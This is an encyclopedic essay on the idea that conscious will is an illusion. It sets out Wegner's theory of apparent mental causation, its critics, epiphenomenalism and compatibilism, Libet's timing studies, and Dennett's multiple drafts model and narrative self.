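# The Illusion of Conscious Will in Wegner, Dennett, Neuroscience and Information Theory

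## What it means to call conscious will an illusion

"Conscious will" can mean the experience of doing something on purpose or the power that conscious thoughts supposedly have to cause actions. Most people usually treat the two as the same thing. When someone reaches for a cup of coffee, the reach feels like her own doing, and she assumes that her decision to drink moved her arm. The Harvard psychologist Daniel Wegner argued in *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002) that the feeling and the power are separate, and that confusing them creates an illusion. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and several popular writers on the brain have defended related views. On all of these accounts, the brain constructs the experience of conscious control, largely by inference or after the fact.

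### A feeling and a force

Wegner illustrated the feeling of conscious will by imagining a woman who lacks it after an ordinary action. She plans to take a shower, spends fifteen minutes in it, and agrees afterwards that she has had a shower, but reports no sense of having willed it. Nobody could correct her, even by watching, because her report is the only evidence of whether she had that feeling. Wegner took this notion of will as a feeling from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of liberty and necessity*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume used "the will" to mean only "the internal impression we feel and are conscious of" when we knowingly move the body or bring something new to mind. He thought it impossible and needless to define this impression further.

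People who talk of will power have the other sense in mind. They credit the will with keeping them away from the biscuits, and they call a friend strong-willed as if will were a property like a car's colour. Wegner objected that such a force can be invoked to explain any action but does not help predict what anyone will do. Hume's account of causation also makes it hard to see how anyone could feel this force at work. Someone watching a bowling ball scatter the pins sees the ball arrive and the pins fly off, but does not see the causing itself. We get the idea of a cause from meeting the same pair of events again and again. Hume held that motives and actions are related in the same way. His example is a prisoner hoping to escape, who counts on the gaoler's obstinacy as firmly as on the thickness of the walls and learns about both from experience. If Hume is right, the coffee drinker knows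 that such decisions and such movements go together, but she does not perceive her decision moving her arm.

Wegner called the reported feeling of willing an act "phenomenal will" and the measured causal effect of conscious thought on the act "empirical will." Researchers have to establish empirical will as they would any other cause, by testing whether the act varies with the thought and by ruling out other causes, including causes of the thought itself. Asking the coffee drinker how the reach felt provides evidence only about phenomenal will.

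Setting the feeling against the facts gives four possibilities, which Wegner laid out in a table. The examples here are partly Wegner's.

| | Feeling of doing | No feeling of doing |
|---|---|---|
| **Doing** | Normal voluntary action: reaching for a cup and feeling that one is reaching | Automatism: pushing a table around at a séance in the belief that a spirit is moving it |
| **Not doing** | Illusion of control: pressing the button for a lift that was coming anyway, and sensing that one has summoned it | Normal inaction: sitting still while somebody else picks up the cup |

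In table-turning, a craze of the mid-nineteenth century, sitters rested their hands on a table and often found it sliding or spinning about the room. The physicist Michael Faraday put force-measuring devices between the hands and the wood and found that the hands were pushing the table. The psychologist Ellen Langer introduced the term "illusion of control" in 1975. A person under this illusion may still be doing something, such as pressing a lift button that does not call the lift.

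Wegner granted that most of daily life falls into the two cells where the feeling of will and the action are both present or both absent. The other two interested him because they show that the feeling and the action can each occur without the other, which suggested to him that separate mental processes might produce them.

### What kind of illusion

An illusion is something that is not as it seems, but it can still exist. The moon is real even though it looks larger near the horizon than overhead. Wegner compared the illusion of conscious will to stage magic. When a magician's assistant appears to float, she really is in the air, but a machine behind the curtain is holding her up. The audience is wrong only about what keeps her there.

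When someone reaches for a cup of coffee, the thought of coffee comes first, the arm moves, and the person feels that they willed the movement. The illusion, if there is one, lies in taking that feeling as a direct view of how the thought and the movement are connected. Walter (2016), in *Kontrollillusionen und das Gefühl der Handlungsurheberschaft*, a German book chapter on illusions of control, quotes Wegner as saying that the feeling of having willed something is "not a direct indication" that the thought brought it about. Wegner later illustrated the point with a tree that topples into a pond. No one expects the tree to know why it fell. But when a person thinks of diving into a pond and then dives, we treat "I decided to" as a privileged inside report of what caused the dive.

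The word "illusion" has misled many readers, who took the book to mean that deciding never makes a difference or that nobody is ever to blame for anything. Dennett warned Wegner before publication that "illusion" was a fighting word, and Wegner had considered milder titles, including *The Construction of Conscious Will*.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Much of the argument about conscious will goes wrong because "conscious will is an illusion" can express at least three claims. The inference claim is that the feeling of will comes from an inference based on cues, not from directly perceiving ourselves cause anything. The inefficacy claim is that conscious intentions do not cause the actions they precede. The no-responsibility claim is that people therefore lack free will, or do not deserve praise and blame.

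Suppose the coffee belongs to a colleague, the woman takes it anyway, and her conscious decision moves her arm. Suppose also that she feels she did it only because she noticed the thought just before the movement and saw no other possible cause. Then the inference claim is true and the inefficacy claim is false. An inferred cause can be the real one, as when a visitor presses a doorbell, hears a ring inside the house, and correctly infers that she rang it.

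Suppose instead that her conscious decision does not cause her arm to move. Unconscious processes in her brain produce both the movement and the thought of taking the coffee. The inefficacy claim is then true. But those processes may have registered whose cup it was, and they might have kept her hand still if the colleague had asked her to leave the coffee alone. Many philosophers hold that this sensitivity to reasons makes people responsible for what they do. If they are right, she is to blame for taking the coffee, and the no-responsibility claim is false.

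Elzein (2020), in *Free Will & Empirical Arguments for Epiphenomenalism*, defends this gap. Elzein reviews the leading philosophical accounts of free will, which require such things as acting on one's choices, responding to reasons, or choosing in line with one's deeper values. On several of these accounts, it matters that the processes behind an action are of a kind the agent can become aware of, but none requires the awareness itself to cause the action. For example, a driver may signal a turn without noticing, yet can explain the signal at once if a passenger asks. In Elzein's view, a conflict arises only for someone who thinks a free choice has to start in a soul separate from the brain.

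The claims are separable in other ways too. Someone might reject responsibility for reasons unrelated to consciousness. Elzein thinks there are compelling reasons to doubt free will, but she doesn't count brain activity before a decision among them. The inefficacy claim also doesn't depend on the inference claim, since a single brain process could cause both the movement and the feeling of willing it without any inference from cues.

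Scholars dispute which of these claims Wegner was making. The philosopher Alfred Mele, like many others, has read him as claiming that intentions never help cause the actions they match. Marvan (2021), in *Was Wegner rejecting mental causality?*, argues that this misreads Wegner, who meant only that the feeling of will is an unreliable guide to what causes what. Marvan's best evidence is Wegner's 2004 reply to the question of whether thought can still cause action: "Of course it can." On the other side, Harvard University's *Conscious Will and Apparent Mental Causation*, a short summary of the theory, ends with the statement that the theory puts in question the common-sense view that conscious will causes action.

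Some of the confusion comes from mixing up an intention with the feeling of willing. As Marvan points out, if I turn on a light, my intention to flip the switch might well be among the causes, but it would be odd to expect my feeling of willing to be one. So someone can deny that the feeling causes the act without accepting the inefficacy claim, which is about intentions.

### Epiphenomenalism

The inefficacy claim is related to an older and broader view, epiphenomenalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) defines it as the view that physical events in the brain cause mental events, but mental events have no effects on anything physical. The Victorian biologist T. H. Huxley, who held this view, compared the mind to a locomotive's steam whistle, which contributes nothing to the engine's work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes another of his comparisons,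 to a clock's bell, which sounds when the works strike it. The psychologist William James, who rejected the view, likened such a mind to a shadow that accompanies a traveller but does not influence his steps.

Our actions regularly follow our decisions, but epiphenomenalists argue that this doesn't show that decisions cause actions. A falling barometer regularly comes before a storm, but a change in the atmosphere causes both. Suppose that a brain event *P*₁ likewise causes both a conscious decision *M* and the next brain event, *P*₂, which leads to the movement. Then *P*₂ will follow *M* every time. In normal conditions, it will even be true that *P*₂ would not have happened without *M*, just as the storm would not have come had the barometer not fallen. So neither the regular sequence nor the thought "I wouldn't have reached if I hadn't decided to" settles whether the decision caused the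 movement.

Philosophers usually arrive at epiphenomenalism by a general argument. If every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, and mental events are not physical, then mental events have nothing left to cause. This conclusion covers pains and tastes as much as intentions, and many philosophers avoid it by holding that mental events are events in the brain. The experimental case for the inefficacy claim rests instead on findings about when people become aware of their decisions and how often they misjudge their own agency, and it concerns conscious intentions in particular. A person could accept that the conscious urge to move a finger comes too late to affect the movement and still think that most of our conscious plans affect what we do.

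It also matters what "conscious" means. Elzein distinguishes between what a mental state feels like, its availability for report and reasoning, and its content, which is what the state is about. The content of the coffee drinker's belief is that there is coffee in the cup. An experiment might show that the feeling of deciding comes after the movement has started, but that would leave open whether her belief about the coffee, or her wanting some, helped to move her arm.

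### Determinism and compatibilism

Determinism is the thesis that earlier events, together with the laws of nature, necessitate everything that happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, there is no agreement on whether it is true or whether anyone could find out. People often bring determinism into discussions of conscious will, but it concerns whether causes fix their effects, while the inefficacy claim concerns which events are among the causes. In a deterministic world, earlier events could fix a conscious decision, and that decision could still be an indispensable cause of the arm's movement. In a world with some chance in it, brain events might make a movement merely likely while the conscious decision played no part in causing it.

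Determinism does seem to threaten free will, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives two reasons. If the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future, no one can ever do anything other than what they do. And if the conditions that guarantee an action were in place long before the agent was born, the agent is not the action's ultimate source. We ordinarily think of picking up a cup of coffee as something we do and of a heartbeat as something that happens in us. If determinism is true, that difference can seem superficial.

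Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if every action has prior causes. Thomas Hobbes gave an early version in the seventeenth century, saying that people are free when they find "no stop" in doing what they want. In the *Treatise*, Hume equated liberty with chance and argued against it. He changed his terms in the later *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, where he maintained that everyone had always accepted both liberty and necessity, in any reasonable sense of the words, and that the dispute was merely verbal.

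Compatibilists in this tradition had to explain how someone whose actions have such causes could have done otherwise. They answered that she would have done otherwise if she had wanted to. This was too generous, because it counts some people as able to do otherwise when they are not. Suppose a girl, Danielle, has a psychological condition that makes her incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father offers her a choice of two puppies, one blond and one black, and she happily picks up the black one. She would have picked up the blond one if she had wanted to, but she could not have wanted to. Many later compatibilists no longer require alternatives and ask instead whether people respond to reasons or act on desires they endorse. Dennett, who is one of them, asked in 1984 which "varieties of free will" are "worth wanting".

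### Where the idea came from

Hume's account of the will as an impression is the usual starting point for the modern idea. In the 1980s the American physiologist Benjamin Libet reported that electrical activity in the brain began to build up before the moment people said they felt the urge to move. In 1991 Dennett's *Consciousness Explained* argued against the idea that everything comes together for an inner observer in a single place in the brain. The same year, *The User Illusion*, by the Danish science writer Tor Nørretranders, drew on information theory to argue that consciousness has access to very little of what the brain takes in. In 1999 Wegner and Thalia Wheatley published the theory of apparent mental causation, according to which people feel they have willed an action when a thought consistent with it comes just before it and they see no other cause. Wegner's *The Illusion of Conscious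 Will* followed in 2002.

These ideas are connected more by similarity than by influence. Wegner called Hume the clearest early forerunner of the theory, but admitted to not having studied Hume on the point until the project was half done. Wegner also insisted that the theory did not depend on Libet's findings, because it addressed why actions feel willed, and that question remains no matter when the feeling occurs.

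## Wegner's theory of how the feeling of will arises

In *Apparent Mental Causation*, Wegner and Wheatley proposed that an action feels willed when people infer that their own thought caused it, whatever its actual cause. Someone who sees one billiard ball roll up to another, and the other roll away, infers that the first moved the second. In much the same way, someone who notices a thought of acting and then notices the action infers that the thought caused it.

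### The model

In Wegner's theory, when a woman reaches for her coffee, one unconscious process in her brain produces the conscious thought of drinking and another produces the movement of her arm. The two processes may or may not influence each other, and she is aware of neither. She notices only the thought and then the reach, infers that the thought caused the reach, and so feels that she willed it. The more strongly she infers the connection, the stronger the feeling.

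In Wegner and Wheatley's diagram of the theory, arrows for real causes run from one unconscious process to the thought and from a second to the action. An arrow for an apparent cause runs from the thought to the action. Much of the later argument about the theory is about the absence of any real-cause arrow from the thought.

They also needed a way to identify voluntary actions without relying on the feeling they hoped to explain. They borrowed one from animal research, in which an action counts as voluntary if instructions or rewards can start or stop it. By that test, people who push a table at a séance act voluntarily even though they have no feeling of willing the movement.

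The model's reasoning relies on the third-variable problem, which the barometer and the storm illustrated. Wegner and Wheatley pointed out that some unconscious event might cause both a thought and the action that follows it. The coffee drinker could not rule this out by paying closer attention, because the thought and the reach would seem the same to her either way. She therefore can't tell from her feeling what caused the reach, but this doesn't show that a hidden common cause was at work. Even if an unconscious event came first, it might have caused the reach by causing the thought.

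Wegner took the details of his comparison with stage magic from the social psychologist Harold Kelley. In Kelley's analysis, a trick has a real causal sequence, which the magician hides, and an apparent one, which the audience sees. For example, the magician puts a rabbit into a hat while everyone is looking elsewhere, then seems to pull it out of an empty hat. In *Self is Magic*, Wegner (2006) asked what a robot would need in order to believe in its own magic. It would have to perceive events, form theories about their causes and apply those theories to itself. Above all, its self-knowledge would have to be incomplete, because a robot that could follow every signal to its motors would see how the trick worked.

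Wegner (2003) suggested in *The Mind's Self-Portrait* why human self-knowledge might be incomplete. Watching a mental process takes resources that the process needs. There may also be a logical limit, because a system can't have a full account of how it worked something out until it has finished doing so.

The comparison with magic has a weakness. In a trick, the apparent cause is never the real one, but Wegner and Wheatley thought the apparent and real causes of our actions probably coincide some of the time.

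### Priority, consistency and exclusivity

To find out when people draw the inference, Wegner and Wheatley imagined someone in a park on a windless day. She looks at a branch, thinks it is about to move, and it does. She looks away, looks back, has the same thought, and it moves again. She would soon feel that she was somehow moving it. In their view, we are in the same position with our own arms and legs, because our ideas about what they will do keep turning out right.

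Three conditions support the feeling of will, and they resemble those that the psychologist Albert Michotte found when he showed people moving shapes. If one shape reaches another and the second moves off at once, viewers see the first as launching the second. If the second shape waits, or leaves before contact, viewers no longer see a launch.

**Priority** means that the thought comes a suitable interval before the action. If the woman thought of the branch moving only after it moved, she would take the thought for a memory or a perception. A thought can also come too early. Suppose an employee thinks of tipping soup over her boss's head, forgets the idea, and does it days later at a quiet dinner. Wegner and Wheatley expected that she would hardly feel she had willed it.

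Wegner and Wheatley acknowledged that little was known about how long before an act a thought could occur and still produce a feeling of will, and they offered two guesses. The shorter is about three seconds, which is about how long it tends to take a Necker cube, a line drawing that can appear to face either of two ways, to flip. The thought may have to be that recent if linking it to the act is like seeing. The longer guess is about thirty seconds, roughly the limit for holding an item in short-term memory without rehearsing it. It would apply if people only had to have the thought and the act in memory together. Neither figure comes from measuring the feeling of will, and their I Spy experiment, in which a partner secretly steered a shared cursor, tried only four timings.

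Either guess implies that a plan made last week contributes little to the feeling of will unless it comes back to mind just before the act.

**Consistency** means that the thought fits the action. If the woman thought of the branch moving and a nearby chicken dropped to its knees instead, she would not feel responsible for the chicken. The thought may be just the name of an act or an image of its result, rather than a stated intention. Wegner and Wheatley used this condition to explain why people who hold a weight on a chain often feel that it swings by itself. Moving the hand one way pushes the weight the other way, so they lose track of how their movements relate to the swing. But the weight usually swings as they expect, so in one sense the thought and the event do match, and the condition doesn't specify which thought has to match which event.

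**Exclusivity** means no other cause is apparent. If the woman saw a lumberjack shaking the branch, she would credit him with moving it. Rival causes can also lie within the person. Someone who knows that he eats crisps compulsively may feel that he didn't really will the next bag, even if he thought about it beforehand. Hypnosis may weaken the feeling of will because the hypnotist's suggestion comes before the subject's own thought. People tend to give more credit to earlier events in a chain, so the subject may see his thoughts as echoes of the hypnotist's words.

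Wegner's conditions are probably not enough to produce the ordinary feeling of acting. Nahmias (2005), in *Agency, authorship, and illusion*, discusses Christina, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who had lost proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. She learned to move by watching her body. Her intentions came before her movements, matched them and had no obvious rival causes, yet she described herself as disembodied. Nahmias concludes that feedback from the body also matters. But Christina complained of losing her sense of herself, which may not be the same as failing to feel that she was the one moving.

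Wegner and Wheatley answered part of this. They accepted that sensations from muscles and joints contribute to the feeling of effort, but argued that these can't be the whole explanation, because people also feel will when they concentrate or think. They also noticed that a person can expect to sneeze, and then sneeze, without feeling that she willed it. They explained this by suggesting that she has learned that sneezes happen without thoughts. This may well be true, but it adds a condition to the original three.

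By 2004, Wegner had widened the theory to include an "authorship processing" system that estimates who did what from many cues, of which a prior thought is only one. Muscle sense, joint movement, balance and sight also provide information about whether we are acting. Wegner thought that people readily discount this evidence when someone else might be responsible, and that even a hint of a command can be enough to make them do so. The wider theory explains Christina and the sneeze better, but makes it harder to predict how strong the feeling will be when the cues conflict.

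The conditions may not be necessary either. A guitarist playing well doesn't think of each note before playing it, and Wegner believed that skilled performers lose some of their sense of authorship as a result. Nahmias thinks this misdescribes the experience, since the guitarist feels that the music is hers, perhaps because of earlier practice and a general plan to play. He distinguishes agency, the feeling that an intention produced a particular movement, from authorship, the feeling that one is the source of a whole performance. Both men relied largely on their own sense of the experience, and Nahmias complains that nobody had studied it properly.

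### An emotion of authorship

If thoughts about actions might not cause them, it is puzzling that we have so many. Wegner called these thoughts previews and suggested that they evolved partly for social reasons. People who know what they are about to do can tell others, who can then help or get out of the way. He compared previews to a car's turn signals.

Previews also make possible the feeling of will, which Wegner called an "authorship emotion". It marks some events as one's own doing, so that a person can tell a lamp she switched on from one that came on by itself. Once she feels that an act is hers, she can feel pride or guilt about it. She gradually learns from her memories of such acts what she can do and what sort of person she is. Wegner thought the self was this store of knowledge and did not originate actions.

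Moral emotions follow the feeling of authorship even when that feeling is mistaken. Wegner gave the example of someone who curses an elderly relative under her breath and feels to blame when the relative later falls and breaks a hip. In a 2004 reply to commentators on his book, he distinguished responsibility from causation. He thought that causation is a relation between events, while responsibility requires a person who regards the act as her own. A jury can assign responsibility for practical purposes, but he thought it matters more whether the accused accepts it.

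His example of the relative shows the difficulty with this view, because the woman fully accepts responsibility for the broken hip but is not responsible for it. The feeling may help people take responsibility, but it doesn't determine whether they are responsible.

Wegner also told his commentators that the feeling can affect what happens next. A person who feels that she hurt a friend deliberately may apologise or behave differently in future, so the feeling may have effects even if it was wrong about the act that prompted it. In his commentary, Dennett separately questioned who inside the brain is supposed to be using the feeling as a guide.

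### What Wegner claimed

On the plainest reading, all of this supports only the inference claim, but Wegner often wrote as though it also supported the inefficacy claim, sometimes within a few lines of denying it.

Wegner sometimes denied that conscious thought causes action and sometimes left the question open. In the last paragraph of their article, Wegner and Wheatley allow that our thoughts may have "deep, important, and unconscious causal connections to our actions", but their next sentence begins, "Believing that our conscious thoughts cause our actions is an error". In *The mind's best trick*, Wegner asked whether the theory means that conscious thought does not cause action, and answered, "It does not mean this at all." In *The Mind's Self-Portrait*, from the same year, he wrote that people see themselves as intending things but "do not really intend", and two sentences later he described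 the theory as "mute" on whether their thoughts cause their actions. In a 2005 chapter, he wrote that he had left the question of whether thought causes action "in peace", and on the same page that, to be accurate, we should speak of "virtual agency" rather than of intention.

Marvan blames the confusion on the diagram, which looks like a general theory of how actions come about, with conscious thought left out. Wegner meant it to explain only how the feeling of will arises. In his book, he contrasted how that feeling is produced with "real mental causation", which would be an odd phrase to use if he thought there was no such thing. Marvan also argues that charity favors a reading on which Wegner was consistent, because if he denied that thoughts cause actions, he inexplicably kept taking the denial back.

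A charitable reading can make sense of some of the awkward passages, since the "error" might lie in trusting the feeling, whether or not the thought caused the act. But Wegner and Wheatley compare the error to believing that a rabbit popped out of an empty hat, and that belief is false as well as badly supported. The turn-signal comparison also suggests that the thought doesn't cause the act, since turn signals don't turn the car. It seems fairest to say that the theory concerns only the feeling, as Marvan argues, and that Wegner sometimes claimed more than the theory could show.

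In a 2004 commentary, the neuroscientist Anthony Jack and the philosopher Philip Robbins distinguished two things Wegner might mean. One is that conscious intentions never produce behaviour. They thought this almost certainly false, and noted that Wegner assumed the contrary in his own work. He had found that a hand-held pendulum is especially likely to swing in a given direction when the person holding it is trying to prevent that. The conscious effort affects the swing, though the effect is the opposite of what the person wants.

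Wegner might instead mean that we lack direct access to the causes of our actions. Jack and Robbins agreed with that, but denied that it makes conscious will an illusion. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even after we measure them. Jack and Robbins argued that our belief that we directly see what causes our actions is not forced on us in this way, but is a mistaken theory we can give up. Wegner ended his book by calling selves, minds and agency illusions too. They argued that he could reach that conclusion only if our experience forced a single false picture of the mind on us, and that it doesn't.

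Nahmias considers a wider range of meanings. He says an experience is illusory if it presents something as having a feature it lacks, so we have to ask what the coffee drinker's experience presents. She might feel like an immaterial self directing her body. Nahmias doubts that ordinary experience is so elaborate, and Wegner's evidence would have little bearing on such a feeling anyway. She might instead feel that she couldn't be wrong about why she reached, but most people have learned from friends or novels that they sometimes misjudge their own motives.

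When a person feels her intention move her arm but is unaware of the nerve activity in between, Nahmias would call her experience incomplete. We see one billiard ball move another without seeing what their molecules do, and we don't call that an illusion. Her experience would be illusory if it were regularly false that her intention moved her arm.

Nahmias accepts that the experience of will would be an illusion if the brain processes behind conscious intentions never influenced the processes that produce movement, as in Wegner's diagram. But he says that showing this lack of influence would take evidence about connections in the brain, which Wegner doesn't offer. He also thinks it unlikely that the processes are separate in this way, because the brain is so densely interconnected. He had already objected in 2002 that cases in which the feeling of will occurs without the action, or the action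 without the feeling, are not enough to show this.

In his reply, Wegner explained that he meant the illusion of a cause that knows itself, which he illustrated with the dive into the pond. He also argued that if the feeling of will is sometimes mistaken, we should conclude that it is never correct. If the feeling were a direct report of some actions and a fabrication for others, the mind would need a separate system for each kind and a third to choose between them. He thought it simpler to suppose that one system produces actions and another estimates who produced them.

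Wegner added that the estimates are right much of the time, so by "never correct" he must have meant "never a direct report". Read this way, this is a reasonable argument for the inference claim. It does not bear on the inefficacy claim, because the second system could make its estimates in the same way whether or not intentions helped cause actions.

The psychologist Max Velmans accepts the inefficacy claim but argues that voluntary decisions are still conscious in two important senses. In *Why Conscious Free Will Both Is and Isn’t an Illusion*, he says that we can call a mental process conscious because we are aware of it, because it results in an experience, or because the experience plays a causal role in it. He thinks that voluntary decisions are conscious only in the first two senses. He agrees with Wegner that the feeling of will helps to build a sense of responsibility, but only as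 a true account from the person's own point of view. He thinks this account is still epiphenomenalist, because the sense of responsibility is another experience, and unconscious processes produce it just as they produce the feeling of will.

But those unconscious processes are real. They weigh a person's needs and goals against the likely consequences, and when she feels free to choose or refuse, she usually is. Velmans compares her feeling to a billiard player's view of the balls as smooth, solid objects that knock into each other, which is crude physics but accurate enough to play the game. He counts the unconscious processes as part of the person, so she is responsible for what she does even if her conscious experience does not cause it.

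## Dennett on the self, the timing of decisions and the user illusion

Like Velmans, Dennett counted a person's unconscious processes as part of her, and whatever they bring about as her own doing. He reached this view through a general theory of consciousness. He thought results like Wegner's and Libet's alarm people because they imagine a conscious self somewhere in the brain, waiting to hear what the rest of the brain has decided. Dennett denied that any such place or listener exists. From the 1980s onwards, he defended free will and moral responsibility.

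### No place where it all comes together

René Descartes thought that signals from the senses reached an immaterial mind through the pineal gland, a small organ in the middle of the brain, and that the mind sent its decisions back the same way. Hardly any scientist believes this now. But Dennett and Kinsbourne, writing in *Time and the Observer* (1992), argued that many scientists had given up Descartes's immaterial mind while keeping the central meeting place. Dennett called that imagined place the Cartesian Theatre, because everything a person experiences is supposed to come together there for an inner observer to watch. (His co-author, Marcel Kinsbourne, was a neuropsychologist.)

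Nothing in the brain's anatomy suggests a Cartesian theatre, and such a theatre wouldn't explain much anyway. An observer who sat in it and saw, understood and decided would need all the abilities the theory was meant to explain, and so would any smaller observer inside that one.

The theatre also makes the timing of experience look simpler than it is. When a firework goes off far away, the flash reaches a spectator before the bang, but it is less clear what counts as arriving inside her head. Light travels faster than sound, but the brain takes longer to process it. If we measure arrival by how quickly people press a button, sight and sound arrive together when the source is about ten metres away. But a button press is only one possible measure. Signals reach the parts of the brain that deal with colour, movement and speech at different times, and a signal that reaches one of them first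 may reach another second.

Dennett and Kinsbourne instead proposed the multiple drafts model, in which many processes work in parallel, detecting features of the world and revising one another's results over hundreds of milliseconds. Once one process has registered that a light is green, the brain doesn't have to show the green again to a central viewer. Some results fade with no lasting effect, and others affect what the person does, remembers or says. Her account of her experience will depend partly on when someone asks for it. Asking too early disrupts the processing, and by the next day she may have forgotten what happened or remember a neater version of it.

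They compared this to an author who emails drafts to colleagues and revises the text as comments come in. If the readers who matter have all read an early draft, picking one version as the published one is arbitrary. In the same way, they thought, no version of what happened is the official record of a person's consciousness.

### A spot that changes colour

When two nearby spots light up in quick succession, people see a single spot move from one place to the other. The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked what people would see if the spots had different colours, and Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau ran the experiment in 1976. People who saw a red spot and then a green one reported a moving spot that turned abruptly from red to green about halfway across, an effect called the colour phi illusion.

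The green spot lit up 200 milliseconds after the red one. Until then, the brain could not have had any information that green was coming. Yet people seemed to see the spot turn green before it reached the second position.

Dennett and Kinsbourne described two ways this might happen. The first, which they called Orwellian, is named after the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *1984*, which rewrites the historical record. On this account, a person consciously sees a still red spot and then a still green one, but within a fraction of a second a false memory of a moving spot replaces the true one. They called the second account Stalinesque, after Stalin's show trials. On this account, the red spot stays out of consciousness until the green one has registered, and the brain adds the movement before the person experiences the sequence. She remembers her experience accurately, but the movement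 she experienced never happened.

A reaction-time test can't decide between the Orwellian and Stalinesque accounts. Suppose we ask people to press a button as soon as they are conscious of a red spot. Dennett and Kinsbourne expected them to press equally fast whether or not a green spot followed, which would leave no room for a 200-millisecond wait. A defender of the Orwellian account would conclude that they were conscious of the red spot when they started to press. But a defender of the Stalinesque account could reply that they started to press before they were conscious of it. Each side can explain every report and button press this way. The people tested can't settle the question either, because on both accounts the experience would seem the same to them.

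The two sides agree about which processes take place in the brain, and when and where. They disagree only about whether the false content comes in before or after the moment of consciousness. Dennett and Kinsbourne called this "a difference that makes no difference" and concluded that there is no such moment.

The illusion alone can't establish that conclusion, because there can be facts that no one is able to discover. Dennett made this point himself in *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, an essay based on a 1983 talk. Aristotle either had a mole on his left shoulder blade or didn't, though we may never find out. The question of whether Sherlock Holmes had one has no answer, because Conan Doyle's stories don't settle it and nothing else can. Dennett and Kinsbourne have to show that the moment of becoming conscious is like Holmes's mole, not Aristotle's. They argue that no stage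 in the brain's processing does anything special that would make it the start of consciousness.

Some theorists think there is such a stage, perhaps when the activity that represents something passes a threshold across much of the cortex. Dennett and Kinsbourne accepted that scientists might be able to time such changes, but replied that the order of the changes would not determine the order in which events seem to happen unless some mechanism in the brain also detected it. This seems right, but an experience could begin at a definite time and still misrepresent when things happened. Colour phi is therefore good evidence that the brain works out the order of events that we experience, but much weaker evidence that experiences have no exact time.

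### When a decision becomes conscious

Dennett and Kinsbourne illustrated the better-supported point with the Battle of New Orleans. British soldiers fought it in January 1815, fifteen days after diplomats in Belgium had signed a peace treaty. A commander in Calcutta who heard about the battle before the treaty could still work out from the dates on the letters that the treaty came first. Similarly, the brain may represent one event as earlier than another regardless of the order in which the signals arrive.

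In Libet's experiments, people used a moving spot on a clock to time each spontaneous urge to flex a hand. Preparatory brain activity began a few hundred milliseconds before the time they reported, known as W. If there were a Cartesian Theatre, this would mean that people watch their own decisions on a tape delay and can at most call off an action already under way. Dennett and Kinsbourne thought this picture incoherent, because calling off an action would also be a conscious decision and so should need several hundred milliseconds of preparation too.

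They also questioned what W measures. A person in Libet's experiment has to judge where the spot was when her intention began. Her brain represents the spot's brightness, position and motion in different places and at different times. Relating any of these to an intention is a further task, which takes time and which nobody has to do in ordinary life. Her answer gives the time at which she judges the intention to have begun, but her brain may have settled on that time later, just as a letter may be written after the date on it.

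W therefore does not directly measure when the decision became conscious. Dennett went further and argued that asking for that moment is a mistake. If deciding to pick up a cup takes several hundred milliseconds and involves many parts of the brain, the coffee drinker is deciding throughout that time, and there need be no further moment when the finished decision reaches her.

Dennett and Kinsbourne preferred an experiment by the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter, whose patients had electrodes in the motor cortex, an area that controls movement. The patients looked through slides at their own pace, pressing a button to see the next one. The button was a dummy, and the signal from each patient's motor cortex advanced the projector instead. The patients were startled because the slide changed just as they were about to press the button but, it seemed to them, before they had decided to. They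 found themselves pressing it anyway and worrying that the projector would skip a slide.

Unlike Libet's volunteers, these patients didn't have to time anything. They expected a result from their own action and noticed that it came too soon. Even so, Dennett and Kinsbourne denied that the experiment could show when the decision became conscious. If adding a delay of 300 milliseconds made the projector seem normal again, that would only tell us how long after the signal the brain expects to see a new slide. Grey Walter apparently never tried adding a delay, and Dennett and Kinsbourne cite only a talk he gave in Oxford in 1963, so the result is weak evidence.

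Dennett and Kinsbourne's argument about timing applies only to short intervals. They thought the ordinary distinction between what a person has and hasn't yet experienced breaks down over a few hundred milliseconds but holds over longer periods. Later researchers reported brain activity that helped predict people's choices several seconds before they were aware of choosing. For a gap that long, Dennett has to rely on his claim that the person includes the processes at work during it.

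### The self as a centre of narrative gravity

Dennett thought that a self is an abstraction, like a centre of gravity in physics. We can use a chair's centre of gravity to predict when the chair will fall over, but it is not one of the chair's parts. Even if it always coincided with a particular atom, it would not be that atom. Similarly, we make sense of what people do by treating each of them as a single character with a history, beliefs and wishes, and the self is the point around which such a story holds together. He thought that a neuroscientist who looked for the cell that is the self would be making the same mistake as someone who looked for the atom that is the centre of gravity.

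An abstraction can still explain things. If someone asks why a lamp doesn't tip over, "because its centre of gravity is so low" is as good an answer as "because it's nailed to the table".

Herman Melville invented Ishmael, but Dennett argued that a fictional self doesn't need a real self to invent it. He imagined a machine that writes novels but isn't conscious. It prints a story that begins "Call me Gilbert". Its designers give it wheels and a television camera, and the story starts to match what happens to the machine. If someone hits the machine with a baseball bat, Gilbert soon gets hit with one in the story. If someone locks it in a closet, it calls for help, and whoever lets it out gets a thank-you note from Gilbert. Readers can learn all about Gilbert, although the machine contains no self that made him up.

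The story of Gilbert makes it plausible that a coherent life story doesn't need an inner author. We can learn less from it about what it is like to have a self, because people are conscious and Dennett stipulates that the machine is not.

Human stories also remain unfinished. Dennett imagined asking John Updike, who had written several novels about Rabbit Angstrom, for another one about Rabbit's youth. Updike would be inventing new facts, not revealing ones he had kept to himself, and Rabbit would become a more definite character. Dennett thought that we prompt each other in this way all the time. When a friend asks the coffee drinker why she has been so short-tempered lately, her answer may partly report what was already true of her and partly settle what is true.

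### An interface for other people

Someone who drags a file into a folder on a computer screen doesn't need to know what happens on the disk, where there is no folder. Computer designers call such a simplified picture a user illusion. In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett applied the term to consciousness, as Nørretranders did in the same year. Dennett returned to the idea in *Freedom Evolves* (2003), where he describes the self as giving us a "limited, metaphorical outlook" on what goes on in our brains (quoted in Stephen Morris's *The Impact of Neuroscience on the Free Will Debate*, 2009).

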